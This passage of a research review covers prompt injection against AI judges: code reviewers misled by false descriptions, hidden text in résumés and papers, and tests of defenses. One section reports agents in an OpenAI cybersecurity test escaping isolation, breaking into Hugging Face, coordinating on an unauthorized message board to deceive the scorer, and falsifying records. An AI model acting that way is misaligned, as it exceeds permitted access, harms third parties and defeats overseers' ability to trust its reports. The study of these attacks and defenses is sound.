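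Shahriar and colleagues argue that looking harder at a beginner's code shouldn't increase false alarms, because closer scrutiny of harmless code would find nothing. They are responding to a possible defense of the models, that a reviewer should examine a beginner's code more closely.

Most cues affected detection less for flaws that a model can recognize from a familiar pattern than for flaws that require following the program's logic. The author's reputation changed detection by about 9 points for the first kind and 17 for the second.

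This difference may help explain why Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, found almost no effect from misleading comments. Thornton gave eight models 100 short code samples, each with one vulnerability, and compared the bare code with versions whose comments falsely claimed it was safe. Detection rates changed by at most five percentage points in either direction, and none of the changes was statistically significant. But most samples had only 15 to 60 lines, and the five commercial models found 89% to 96% of the flaws in the bare code. A comment is unlikely to hide a flaw that is so easy to detect. Thornton also didn't measure false alarms, so the detection rates could be high partly because some models flag nearly everything.

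A warning in the prompt offers only partial protection. Shahriar and colleagues tested two warnings, one mild and one more explicit, that told the models to disregard everything except the code. The explicit warning greatly reduced the effect of misleading text on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the text still suppressed 39% to 88% of the detections that the five open models had made without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed slightly more flaws with either warning than without one.

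### SEVRA-BENCH

The models in these experiments mostly gave opinions on isolated pieces of code. *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers that could explore a whole project and had to approve or reject a pull request. The researchers reversed 150 historical security fixes, so that each change brought back a real vulnerability. They then presented every change with 15 kinds of misleading description, which gave 2,250 pull requests.

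To focus on difficult cases, the researchers had two inexpensive models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 nano, review every case and discarded those that both rejected. The remaining 1,062 cases form the challenge set. Eight models, including those two, each reviewed the set once. They were prompted to do an ordinary review, with no mention of security.

Melo and colleagues report two measures:

refusal rate = rejected pull requests / all pull requests

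security reason rate = pull requests rejected because of the security flaw / all pull requests

A language model decides whether a rejection counts toward the second measure, and the researchers spot-checked its decisions.

Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 (an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI) did best, each rejecting roughly 70% or more of the pull requests under every kind of description. The other five models scored about 20 points lower on average, and they rejected fewer than 40% under the most effective descriptions.

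Reviewers did much better when they could easily check the author's claims. They often caught a description that the diff contradicted, such as one that mentioned tests the author hadn't added. They did worse when the description cited something outside the project, such as an earlier decision or the needs of other software. GLM-5 was weakest against claims of prior approval. Of the changes it accepted on the basis of such a claim, it rejected over 80% when the same code came with a different description, so in most of these cases the verdict depended on the description.

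Appeals to urgency had much less consistent effects. Grok Code Fast rejected only 10% of the pull requests that used them, while DeepSeek V4-Flash rejected 80%, often after longer reasoning.

The best reviewers, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, gave a security reason for more than 80% of the changes that allowed attackers to inject database commands or program code. For use-after-free errors, in which a program uses memory it has already released, the rates were only 30% and 20%. Reviewers often described the programming error correctly without mentioning that an attacker could exploit it, so these rates understate how many errors they noticed.

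The refusal rate is hard to interpret because every pull request in the benchmark is malicious, so a reviewer that rejected everything would score 100%. The earlier experiments found many false alarms, so a high refusal rate could come from a general readiness to object rather than careful checking. About a quarter of Opus 4.7's reviews explicitly described the submission as deceptive, which suggests some careful checking. Testing the reviewers on honest pull requests would show how much useful work each one blocks.

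The filtering also puts Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 nano at a disadvantage, because the challenge set contains only cases that at least one of them failed. Both models rejected the 1,188 discarded pull requests, so if one of them rejects 40% of the challenge set, it rejects about 72% of all 2,250. This doesn't affect the comparison among the other six models.

SEVRA-BENCH gives each author one attempt, so it doesn't cover adaptive attackers. It also uses published vulnerabilities that the models may have seen in training, so they could score worse on new ones.

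### Hiding the author's explanation

Alexopoulos and colleagues also tested two review systems that real projects use, Anthropic's Claude Code and the commercial service CodeRabbit. They tried to reintroduce 33 known vulnerabilities into isolated copies of 20 projects. Claude Code rejected 16 of 17 changes and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of 16 when the changes had only a neutral description. Stock claims that the code was safe gave no reliable advantage over the neutral description. Submissions adapted to the reviewer passed 32 of 33 times.

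The researchers then hid some or all of the author's text and had the systems review the successful submissions again. The table shows how many of the vulnerabilities the systems still missed, counting three unclear verdicts as misses.

| What the reviewer could not see | Claude Code (of 17) | CodeRabbit (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 17 | 15 |
| Description | 5 | 11 |
| Description and commit message | 1 | 4 |
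| Description and code comments | 1 | 4 |
| All three | 1 | 3 |

Hiding the description alone restored detection in half of the 32 cases. It helped much more with Claude Code than with CodeRabbit. The commit message or comments could still mislead CodeRabbit, so an operator who hides only the most obvious text may get little protection.

With all three parts of the author's text hidden, CodeRabbit still approved four vulnerable changes, the same four it had approved with a neutral description. One of the vulnerabilities affects only a configuration that the project advises against, so that approval is easier to defend. CodeRabbit approved the other three because of a separate bug in its own software. When the researchers simulated a fix for that bug, CodeRabbit rejected those three changes in each of five repeat reviews. Hiding the author's text can remove its influence, but it can't help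 a reviewer that misses the problem in the code itself.

These results are strong, but the researchers had adapted the submissions to reviewers that read the author's text. An attacker who knew the reviewer would see only code would put the effort into the code instead, and the experiment doesn't show how well hiding the text would work against such an attacker.

Hiding the text also makes honest changes harder to review, an effect the study didn't measure because all its submissions were malicious. A reviewer that doesn't know a change's purpose can't judge whether the change achieves it, and may object to something the developer did deliberately. Even a false description can help the reviewer. Claude Code approved one of the vulnerabilities when the description was neutral, but rejected it when the description claimed a protection that the code removed.

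Thornton reports direct but thin evidence of this drawback. Removing comments lowered the detection rate of DeepSeek Chat, the weakest of the commercial models, from 93% to 89%, which Thornton attributes to the loss of useful context. But the model also scored 89% on code that never had comments, and the difference between that score and the 93% was not statistically significant. The comments were also misleading, so if they helped, they may have done so by drawing attention to the flaw.

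More context doesn't always improve a review. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) gave eight models 350 real pull requests and counted how many of the problems raised by human reviewers each model found. The models found 15% to 31% of those problems when they saw only the diff, and all eight did worse as Kumar added file contents and other background. The additions included surrounding code, so the result doesn't show the effect of an author's description alone.

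An operator can use two reviews, one that looks for security flaws in the code alone and another that checks whether the code does what the author says. Thornton tried something similar by reviewing each sample with and without comments and keeping every flaw that either review found. This recovered 35% of the flaws that the models had previously missed, at twice the cost. Giving the model the findings of a static-analysis tool recovered 47% in a single review, but Thornton had chosen only flaws that such tools can detect, so the findings often pointed directly to the flaw. Combining two reviews also combines their false alarms, and developers soon learn to ignore a reviewer that objects to nearly every change.

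## What has been observed in real use

In most of the tests above, researchers wrote the manipulative text or had a model write it. Job applicants, scientists and AI agents have also tried to influence automated judges on their own initiative. The best figures on how often this happens come from résumés.

### Hidden text in résumés

Zhang and colleagues ran a detector for hidden text on 196,682 résumés from two sources at hireEZ. A product that matches candidates with jobs supplied 83,277 résumés, dating from July 2024 to November 2025, and the detector flagged 993 of them (1.19%). Applicant tracking systems supplied the other 113,405, which go back to July 2019, and the detector flagged 1,037 of those (0.91%).

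Data injection made up 90.5% of the flagged cases in the matching product and 95.7% in the tracking systems. The remaining cases were about 140 résumés with hidden instructions, or roughly one in 1,400. Instruction injection is therefore rare among real applicants, although most laboratory research on planted text focuses on it.

Applicants most often hid lists of skills in their résumés. Others hid work experience, credentials or requirements copied from the job advertisement. Zhang and colleagues had only anonymized résumés, so they couldn't check whether applicants had the skills they hid.

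The hidden instructions were unsophisticated. About 28% were simple requests, and about 60% combined several well-known techniques. None appeared to come from the automated searches researchers use to find effective text. *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI* (Akdemir and Levy, 2025) found similar instructions in résumés on the job site Indeed, often using phrases popular online. The paper doesn't report how common these résumés are, but its examples show that the practice occurs on more than one platform.

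### The rise in 2024 and the decline since

Zhang and colleagues write in their summary that hidden injections have become noticeably more common over the past one to two years. Their yearly figures show a jump in 2024 followed by a decline.

| Period | Tracking systems | Matching product |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2019 to end of 2023 | 0.6–0.8% | No data |
| 2024 | About 1.2% | About 1.5% in mid-2024 |
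| Late 2025 | 0.67% | About 1.0% |

Both descriptions can be right, because the number of injected résumés in the matching product kept growing while their share fell. Zhang and colleagues estimated the number by multiplying each month's share by the total volume of résumés. If the share fell by a third, as the table suggests, the total volume must have grown by more than half for the number to rise. An employer may therefore receive more manipulated résumés even though a given applicant is less likely to have sent one. In the tracking systems, the share is back to its level before 2024, and the total volume is unknown.

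Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and that fear of detection caused the decline. Fear of detection is a plausible explanation. Publicity about prompt injection fits less well, because most of the flagged applicants hid keywords, a trick that predates language models and doesn't depend on them. Publicity about AI screening in general may have revived it. The mix of employers and applicants in the tracking systems may also have changed. If the résumés were spread evenly over the 13 half-years, the number flagged per half-year would have risen from about 60 to about 105. That increase is probably too large to be chance, but a few unusual sources could produce it.

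Instructions made up 9.5% of the injections in the matching product, compared with 4.3% in the tracking systems. Because the matching data are more recent, Zhang and colleagues see this as a possible sign of growth. But the two sources also differ in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence of a trend.

### Which applicants hide text

The technology and media industry had by far the most flagged résumés (279 in the matching product and 180 in the tracking systems), mostly because it had so many applicants. Its flagging rates of about 1.26% and 1.04% were only slightly above average. Entertainment and real estate had higher rates, but each had at most 13 flagged résumés, too few for a reliable comparison.

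The pattern for jobs is similar. Engineering and information technology had the most cases, at rates near or slightly above the average. Marketing and project management had higher rates in both sources, so the difference is more likely to be real. Arts and media jobs had the highest rates, again based on very few cases. A language model assigned the industries and jobs, and the researchers estimated the rates from a sample of 5,000 ordinary résumés per source, which adds some error.

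Entry-level and executive candidates hid text more often than average, and managers did so least often. Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher rates to competition for first jobs and the high stakes of executive ones. Applicants with a master's degree hid text slightly more often than those with a bachelor's degree (1.26% against 1.07% in the matching product). Rates were also higher in Asia and Europe than in North America.

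These differences are too small to help an employer decide whom to suspect. In the matching product, candidates with 15 to 20 years of experience had the highest rate of detected hidden text of any experience group, at 1.40%. Zhang and colleagues warn against using the group figures to prejudge applicants.

All these figures are counts of attempts. Zhang and colleagues had no hiring decisions to examine, and they chose not to test the hidden text on working screening systems because doing so might have harmed applicants. Nobody knows whether hidden text won an interview for any of the 2,030 flagged résumés.

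### Hidden instructions in research papers

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported that 17 research papers contained hidden instructions asking AI tools for a good review. The papers were English-language preprints that had not yet gone through formal peer review, most of them in computer science. Their lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea and Columbia University in the United States.

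One author, an associate professor at KAIST, called the hidden text inappropriate and said that the paper, due to appear at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), would be withdrawn. Another author, a professor at Waseda, defended the practice as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI. The professor argued that because many conferences prohibit AI reviewing, text that only an AI can read acts as a check on reviewers who break the rule.

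This defense is weak because a request for praise doesn't expose reviewers who use AI. If the request works, the reviewer submits a favorable report, which benefits the author and gives the editor no reason to suspect that an AI wrote it. An author who wanted to catch such reviewers could have used a marker that didn't affect the verdict.

ICML drew the same distinction in a statement added to its *Publication Ethics* on July 11, 2025. It classed hidden text meant to obtain a favorable review as scientific misconduct, but considered hidden text meant to detect AI reviewers acceptable. ICML had forbidden its reviewers to use language models, but it didn't accept this as an excuse for authors who tried to manipulate reviews. It reasoned that an author who offers a reviewer a bribe is guilty of misconduct even though the reviewer isn't supposed to accept bribes.

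The organizers learned of the problem only after they had chosen the papers, and a preliminary search found a handful of cases among the accepted papers. They did not revoke these acceptances because the conference was about a week away and authors had probably booked their travel. They contacted the authors and reported them to the conference's oversight committee and board.

The rules for 2026 are much stricter. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* forbids any attempt at prompt injection and allows the organizers to reject every submission by any author of the offending paper, even if some authors didn't know about the text. ICML also keeps the names of people who break its ethics rules and may share them with other conferences and journals that ask. The ban covers any text intended to manipulate a language model, so it seems to rule out even a harmless marker if an author plants it. Making co-authors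 liable gives them a reason to check the file before submission, but it can punish people who did nothing wrong.

It is unclear whether the hidden text in the 17 papers influenced any reviews. According to Academica's *Researchers embedded AI prompts in preprints to secure favourable reviews*, the journal Nature noted at the time that nobody knew how often AI reviewers act on such text. Laboratory tests have since shown that the rate varies greatly between models, but they can't show which models real reviewers used.

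### Hidden text that catches reviewers

In 2026, ICML itself used hidden instructions. One of its two policies for reviewers prohibited language models entirely, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. The organizers assigned the prohibition only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy.

The organizers then added hidden text to every submitted paper, telling any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew each paper's phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of drawing any given pair was less than one in ten billion. A person checked every flagged review, since a reviewer might quote the phrases to report them. The organizers estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001.

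*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) reports that this exposed 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing in connection with their own papers, and ICML rejected the 497 papers involved, about 2% of all submissions. It also deleted the flagged reviews and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews were flagged.

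The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews at the conference. The share must have been higher among reviewers who were barred from using AI, because the total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use it. Agarwal and colleagues say the method may catch only the most careless cases, in which someone gives the file to a chatbot and pastes the answer into the form. News of the hidden text was also public for almost the whole review period.

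In each of the 795 cases, a model followed hidden instructions during a real review. An author's hidden request for praise could have reached the same models, so the cases make it more plausible that some authors have gained from hidden text. But a model may be more willing to insert two harmless phrases, which don't change the verdict, than to raise a score.

The NeurIPS conference also hid instructions in papers in 2026, and some researchers objected. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer argues that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Auer found the hidden text after converting a paper to another format, assumed that its authors had planted it, and initially rejected the paper. Auer withdrew that objection to the paper after finding hidden text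 in a second one and reading about it online.

Reviewers may mistake the organizers' text for the author's, which is a serious drawback of the method because innocent authors have more to lose as the rules against authors get tougher. NeurIPS told The Transmitter that it was instructing reviewers who noticed the text not to penalize the paper, but this doesn't help if a reviewer marks a paper down without asking. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, reports overwhelming support from researchers tired of reviews pasted from a chatbot.

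### Agents that tried to influence a grader

AI agents can also try to influence a grader without being told to. The best-documented case came in July 2026, when OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. The models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got around their isolation, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

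Most of the agents involved had already cheated to get the answers to their tasks. They kept going because they had read a public description of the test and concluded that the grader would also check how they had found the answers. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the extra effort did not improve their scores.

OpenAI also gave outside investigators access to records of the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the test had joined an unauthorized message board. They used it largely to look for ways to deceive or tamper with the scorer. They wrongly believed the scorer included a model that would read the record of their work. In about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified some entries, always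 on a small scale.

The two reports differ somewhat on the motive for the break-in. OpenAI describes searching for solutions online as a main motive, whereas Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Both agree that the agents' beliefs about the scorer influenced their actions.

Many of the agents had no honest way to succeed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Training may also have contributed. OpenAI found that attempts to find hidden files or evaluation code became more common during a training run that helped produce the main model, and that the training then reinforced these attempts.

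The incident is strong evidence that agents may try to deceive a model they believe is grading them, even when nobody has suggested it. It can't show whether the deception would have worked, because no model was reading the agents' records. One test of 1,200 agents is also not enough to estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. The tasks involved breaking into software, so tampering may have seemed closer to the assignment than it would in contract review, for example. The counts are approximate because Wijk and colleagues had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

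### Why successful manipulation is undercounted

Someone can recognize a successful manipulation only if they know what the verdict would have been without it. An employer, for example, could remove the hidden text from a résumé and run the judge again, preferably several times because verdicts vary. But an employer who hasn't found the text has no reason to do this, and one who has found it will probably reject the applicant without running the test. The contestant who succeeded won't report it, and the rivals who lost never see the winning submission.

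Searches for hidden text also miss cases. When Zhang and colleagues checked by hand 100 of the 61,151 résumés that both of their detectors had cleared, they found no hidden text. But with a sample of 100, up to about 3% of the cleared résumés could still contain it. That would be about 1,800 résumés, more than twice as many as the two detectors had flagged in that set. On the other hand, about 14% of the flags behind the 1% estimate were probably false alarms. The true rate could be slightly below 1% or well above it.

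The peer-review figures are even less complete. Nikkei Asia searched public preprints, so it couldn't find hidden text in papers submitted only to a conference. In its 2025 statement, ICML mentioned cases among accepted papers but gave no figure for rejected ones. The 2026 method missed reviews whenever the model didn't follow the hidden text. In tests before the deadline, most models followed it more than 80% of the time. At a rate of exactly 80%, the 795 detected reviews would imply that about 200 more escaped for this reason, not counting any that reviewers rewrote before submitting.

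A judge's written reasons can reveal a successful attack, but many systems give the recruiter only a score or a category. Wanjura and colleagues found that failed attempts rarely show up even in the written reasons.

All these counts also leave out influence that requires no hidden text, such as when an applicant's summary wins because the judge prefers AI writing, or when an applicant lies in visible text. Some judges strongly preferred AI-written summaries in experiments, so presentation may well change more verdicts than hidden text does, but no field study has measured this.

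Developers of AI agents usually have a full record of what happened but may still overlook it. An OpenAI team noticed an agent using an improvised message board in late May 2026, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know about it. Monitoring triggered an alert on July 19, after the break-in at Hugging Face. With hindsight, OpenAI then improved its monitoring and found earlier cases in its training records. Anthropic also acknowledges that it is still hard to reliably identify the most worrying behavior before a model's release. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes cases in training where the model showed awareness of a grader without stating it. A monitor that reads only the model's written reasoning would miss these cases.

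## Tests of defenses

An operator can defend a judge by changing what it reads, the judge itself, or how its verdicts are used to make decisions. Any of these changes can hurt honest contestants, because a filter may flag their work and a stricter judge may reject it. A useful test therefore measures how many attacks still succeed, the number of false alarms, and the cost of the defense.

### Comparing the page with the extracted text

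Hidden text has to be readable by software but invisible to people, so a detector can look for that mismatch. Zhang and colleagues built two such detectors, and hireEZ now uses both.

The cheaper defense, the Hybrid Cascade Detector (HCD), first uses fixed rules to find text that a person would struggle to see on the page. Only about 2% of résumés contain any. A language model then reads just those excerpts and decides whether each looks like an attempt to influence the screening or a formatting accident. The Visual Discrepancy Analyzer (VDA) uses a model to compare pictures of the pages with the full extracted text and report anything that appears only in the text.

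The researchers ran both detectors on résumés from hireEZ's matching product and checked samples by hand.

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| HCD only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| VDA only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

From these samples, Zhang and colleagues estimate that 86% of HCD's flags and 93% of VDA's were correct. HCD's false alarms came mostly from decorative text, watermarks and unusual headers. VDA sometimes reported visible text as hidden.

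Scaled up, the samples suggest that at least one detector found about 724 manipulated résumés. HCD found 94% of them and VDA found 77%. The true detection rates may be lower, because this count leaves out any that both missed. An operator who acted only when both detectors flagged a résumé would have had no false alarms in the sample but would have missed about 207 of the 724.

HCD takes 1.35 seconds and costs a hundredth of a cent per résumé. VDA takes 25 seconds and costs 134 times as much, or a little more than a cent. VDA can also run out of time on very long résumés, which is a bigger problem. About a quarter of the product's 83,277 résumés dropped out of the comparison, mainly for this reason.

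An operator can also remove hidden text without accusing anyone. Barach recommends extracting only the text visible on the rendered page, so the judge never receives the rest. An applicant loses nothing if this removes a watermark by mistake, but could lose the job over a mistaken accusation.

### Why general-purpose detectors did worse

Several existing tools are designed to detect prompt injection in any kind of text. Zhang and colleagues tested three of them on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. The false-alarm counts below are calculated from the precision the researchers reported.

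| Detector | Manipulated résumés found (of 100) | Honest résumés flagged (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 7 | 5 |
| PromptGuard | 5 | 6 |
| DataSentinel | 87 | About 9,600 |

DataSentinel flagged nearly every résumé, and it flagged honest ones slightly more often than manipulated ones. The other two tools missed almost every manipulated résumé. One reason is that a few planted words are easy to overlook in a long résumé. Another is that these tools look for commands, and only about one in ten injections in this product contains any, so a tool that recognized every command and nothing else would have found about ten of the 100.

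The test can't show how much better hireEZ's own detectors are, because the 100 manipulated résumés were all ones that both had already flagged.

General-purpose filters did somewhat better on short texts, but they also rejected many honest ones. In the RobustJudge experiments on translations, attacks succeeded 59.7% of the time without a defense. Two filters that reject statistically unlikely text cut this to 28% and 22%, but they accepted only 43% and 40% of honest translations. A language model that checked each submission for signs of an attack cut the success rate to 27% and accepted 67% of honest translations, but it required one extra model call per submission.

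Li, Xu and colleagues combine the two kinds of harm in one number:

combined risk = (remaining attack success + lost usefulness) / 2

For filters, lost usefulness is the share of honest work they reject. The language-model check had the lowest combined risk of the eight defenses, at 30.3%. But a judge with no defense rejects no honest work, so its combined risk would be 59.7 / 2, or 29.9%, slightly lower than that of any of the eight.

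### A base-rate example

Giving both harms equal weight makes sense only if attacks are about as common as honest submissions, but attacks are much rarer than that among résumés. Suppose an employer receives 10,000 résumés, 1% of which are manipulated, and uses a detector that catches 90% of the manipulated ones and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones.

manipulated résumés flagged = 100 × 0.90 = 90

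honest résumés flagged = 9,900 × 0.01 = 99

share of flags that are correct = 90 / (90 + 99) = 48%

More than half of the flagged applicants have done nothing wrong, even though the detector clears 99% of honest applicants. Lowering the false-alarm rate would help much more than raising the detection rate. Even if the detector caught all 100 manipulated résumés, the share of correct flags would rise only to 50%.

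| Honest résumés wrongly flagged | Number of false alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 20 | 82% |
| 1% | 99 | 48% |
| 5% | 495 | 15% |
| 33% | 3,267 | 3% |

The rate in the last row is close to the false-alarm rate of the language-model check on translations. The rate in the first row is close to that of HCD, which raised an estimated 110 false alarms on about 61,300 honest résumés. A detector for hidden text needs a false-alarm rate about that low before an employer can take its flags seriously.

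A detector's precision also depends on how common manipulation is among the résumés it checks. If 10% of the résumés were manipulated, 91% of those flagged by the detector in the example would be manipulated. An employer who relies on a detector's published precision without knowing how common manipulation was in the test could be badly misled.

The response to a flag matters at least as much. Automatically rejecting all 189 flagged applicants would be unfair to 99 of them. Having a recruiter spend five minutes on each flag instead would take about 16 hours, or less with a detector like HCD that points to the suspicious passage.

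### Separating the contestant's text from the instructions

The next defense, ResumeShield, is meant to make planted instructions harmless even if nobody detects them. Three filters drop text that wouldn't appear on the page, normalize unusual characters and delete phrases that look like orders to the judge. ResumeShield then puts the remaining text between reserved markers and tells the judge that everything inside them is data. It also removes any copies of the markers from the résumé, so that an applicant can't close the data section early.

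Barach switched these parts on and off in a test with 72 manipulated documents and 32 clean ones.

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| The three filters without markers | 16.7% |
| Markers without filters | 0% |
| Everything | 0% |

The zeros follow from the test's design, because the simulated judge's rules make it ignore any instruction inside the markers. Barach acknowledges that a real model would not always do so.

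Tests on real models are much less encouraging. When Li, Xu and colleagues put markers around translations, attacks succeeded 61.1% of the time, slightly more often than without them. A stricter format, adapted from a method called StruQ, lowered the success rate by 6.5 percentage points. The original StruQ method also trains the model to follow the format, but the researchers did not include that training in their test.

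The filters detected 68 of the 72 attacks and flagged none of the 32 clean documents, but with so few clean documents, a false-alarm rate of several percent could easily have gone unnoticed. All four missed attacks were visible instructions reworded to avoid the phrases the filters check for. Barach sees a dilemma for applicants, because the detector can find hidden text and a recruiter can read visible text, but the second risk exists only if a recruiter opens the file.

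ResumeShield adds only half a millisecond and about 55 tokens per document, so an operator could reasonably use it on every document. However, its first version can't process PDFs, which rules it out for many employers.

### Standardizing grant proposals

Research funders may also face rejected applicants who demand proof that the evaluation followed the rules. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a system that standardizes each application before the judge reads it and records every step.

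The system computes a digital fingerprint of the original file. It then keeps only the readable text and section structure, computes a second fingerprint, and lists anything suspicious it found or removed. The judge runs in a sealed area of the processor that the cloud provider can't read or alter. When the judge finishes, the system signs a record linking both fingerprints to the model, the rubric and the evaluation. An auditor can use this record to confirm that the declared model and rubric assessed the right file. A human panel makes the funding decision.

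This record can settle a dispute over procedure, but it doesn't show that the verdict was fair or correct. Bicakci reports no experiment and no measured costs, so the effect on attacks is unknown. False alarms seem likely, because a proposal to study prompt injection might well contain phrases that the system treats as an attack. Keeping only text would also remove diagrams that a reviewer might need.

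Bicakci wants to keep the rubric and model secret so that applicants can't tailor their applications to them. Hardt and colleagues had doubted that secrecy works for long, and Bicakci accepts that applicants might learn something from which projects get funded. Secrecy probably slows this learning when a funder makes only one round of awards a year.

### Warnings and fine-tuning

The easiest way to change the judge is to add a warning to its prompt. In the RobustJudge tests on translations, attacks succeeded 61.8% of the time with a warning and 63.8% of the time when the prompt repeated the task after the submission. Neither defense was better than none. Prompts with a warning worked much better on some models in the hiring audit by Roy and colleagues, but that audit used a stricter definition of success.

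Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, compared two defenses, a warning and fine-tuning. They matched LinkedIn profiles with job advertisements and had models sort the candidates into strong matches, potential matches and non-matches. An attack succeeded if it moved a candidate up a class. The warning told the model to reject anyone trying to cheat. For the fine-tuning, they took 10,000 examples from general chatbot conversations, inserted an unrelated instruction into each, and trained a model to point out the instruction. None of the training examples came from résumé screening.

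| | No defense | Warning | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded: | | | | |
| Planted instructions | 31% | 19% | 16% | 9% |
| Hidden work experience | 41% | 21% | 25% | 7% |
| Hidden keywords | 16% | 8% | 12% | 7% |
| False changes to the job's requirements | 81% | 81% | 55% | 41% |
| Honest candidates accepted | 46% | 34% | 36% | 27% |

The warning didn't help against text that claimed the employer had relaxed the requirements, perhaps because such text doesn't look like cheating by the candidate. Fine-tuning did help against it, and combining fine-tuning with the warning worked best against every kind of attack.

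The last row shows the harm to honest candidates. Mu and colleagues say the combined defense raises false rejections by 19.4%, measured as a share of all candidates. It rejected about four in ten of the honest candidates whom the undefended model would have accepted. Some of those rejections may have been right, since the undefended model may have been too lenient. When three people rated a sample of these pairings, most of their unanimous verdicts were rejections. Even so, an employer who adopts this defense to stop a 1% problem would change the outcome for far more honest applicants than dishonest ones.

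Letting the judge reason for longer may be a better first step. When GPT-5 mini used minimal reasoning, 95% of the attacks succeeded without the warning and 32% with it. With a high level of reasoning, those rates fell to 21% and 13%. These results are for only one model, and reasoning models had no consistent advantage in the RobustJudge tests.

Operators can also rewrite the whole judging prompt. Li, Xu and colleagues revised one prompt part by part, keeping whatever made a particular attack less successful. The new prompt cut three attacks' average success rate in pairwise comparisons from 62% to 18% on Mistral-7B and from 15% to 4% on Qwen2.5-7B. The rate rose from 2% to 6% on OpenChat-3.5, the model they had used to develop the prompt, although the paper describes the new prompt as consistently better.

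### Committees of different models

In a committee, several models judge the same submission and the majority verdict is used. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) found that attacks on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, succeeded up to 73.8% of the time when it judged alone. With a committee of seven different models, the rate fell to 19.3%.

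The theory behind committees is the Condorcet jury theorem. If the members make mistakes independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority is right more often than a single member, and adding members makes the majority more accurate. For example, if an attack fools each of seven judges 30% of the time and their errors are independent, it fools the majority only 13% of the time. But if it fools each judge 60% of the time, it fools the majority 71% of the time, so the committee is less reliable than a single judge.

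Gemma doesn't meet the theorem's condition on its own, and Maloyan attributes the improvement to the variety of the other members. The members' independence is also doubtful, because attacks built for one open model worked on another up to 62.6% of the time. A committee of similar models could therefore fail together.

The comparison also favors committees because its baseline is the most vulnerable model. Committees should be compared with the best single judge, since an operator could replace the vulnerable model with a more resistant one, which might achieve as much for about a seventh of the cost. Al Masoud and colleagues reviewed an experiment in which attacks succeeded 10% to 19% of the time against committees of seven models and 32% to 67% of the time against individual defenses. They call committees the strongest defense in that experiment. The 19% figure matches Maloyan's, so the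 two results may not be independent.

The choice of models for a judging committee may affect honest contestants more than attackers. When Mu and colleagues had three models judge the same 463 pairings of candidates and jobs without any attack, all three agreed on only 21%. DeepSeek's model rated 80% of the candidates as potential or strong matches, while Google's rated only 20% that highly. Replacing one committee member could therefore change the result for many applicants. However, a mixed committee also reduces the effect of any one model's preference for its own writing.

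### Rescoring against a false answer

Some attacks make a judge accept a submission regardless of the correct answer. To detect them, Liu, Kondo and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems*, have the judge evaluate the same submission twice. The judge first compares it with the true answer, then with a deliberately false answer that the prompt presents as correct.

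- If the judge rejects the submission the first time, the submission is wrong.
- If it accepts the first time and rejects the second, the submission is correct.
- If it accepts both times, the system reports an attack.

For example, if the question asks for the capital of France, the answer "Paris" should pass when the reference answer is "Paris" and fail when the reference answer is "penguin". A submission that passes both times can't have passed because it was correct.

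Liu and colleagues tested this on 600 questions, each with a correct answer, a wrong answer and an attack. The attacks were all of one simple kind and contained no answer.

| Judge | Attacks accepted at first | Attacks accepted after the second check | Correct answers reported as attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.8% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.2% | 0.2% | 2.5% |
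| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.8% | 21.2% | 2.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.7% | 44.2% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 87.2% | 5.5% | 62.5% |

The method worked very well with the three stronger models and poorly with the weaker ones. Llama flagged most correct answers as attacks, which would make it useless in an exam.

The wording of the prompts probably exaggerates both how vulnerable the judges are and how well the defense works. The original prompt told the judge to accept input that "aligns with the question", and these attacks arguably did. That would explain why the most capable model accepted nearly all of them. A clearer prompt might have stopped many. The second prompt specifically addressed this type of input, which helped the judge detect this attack but might not help with others.

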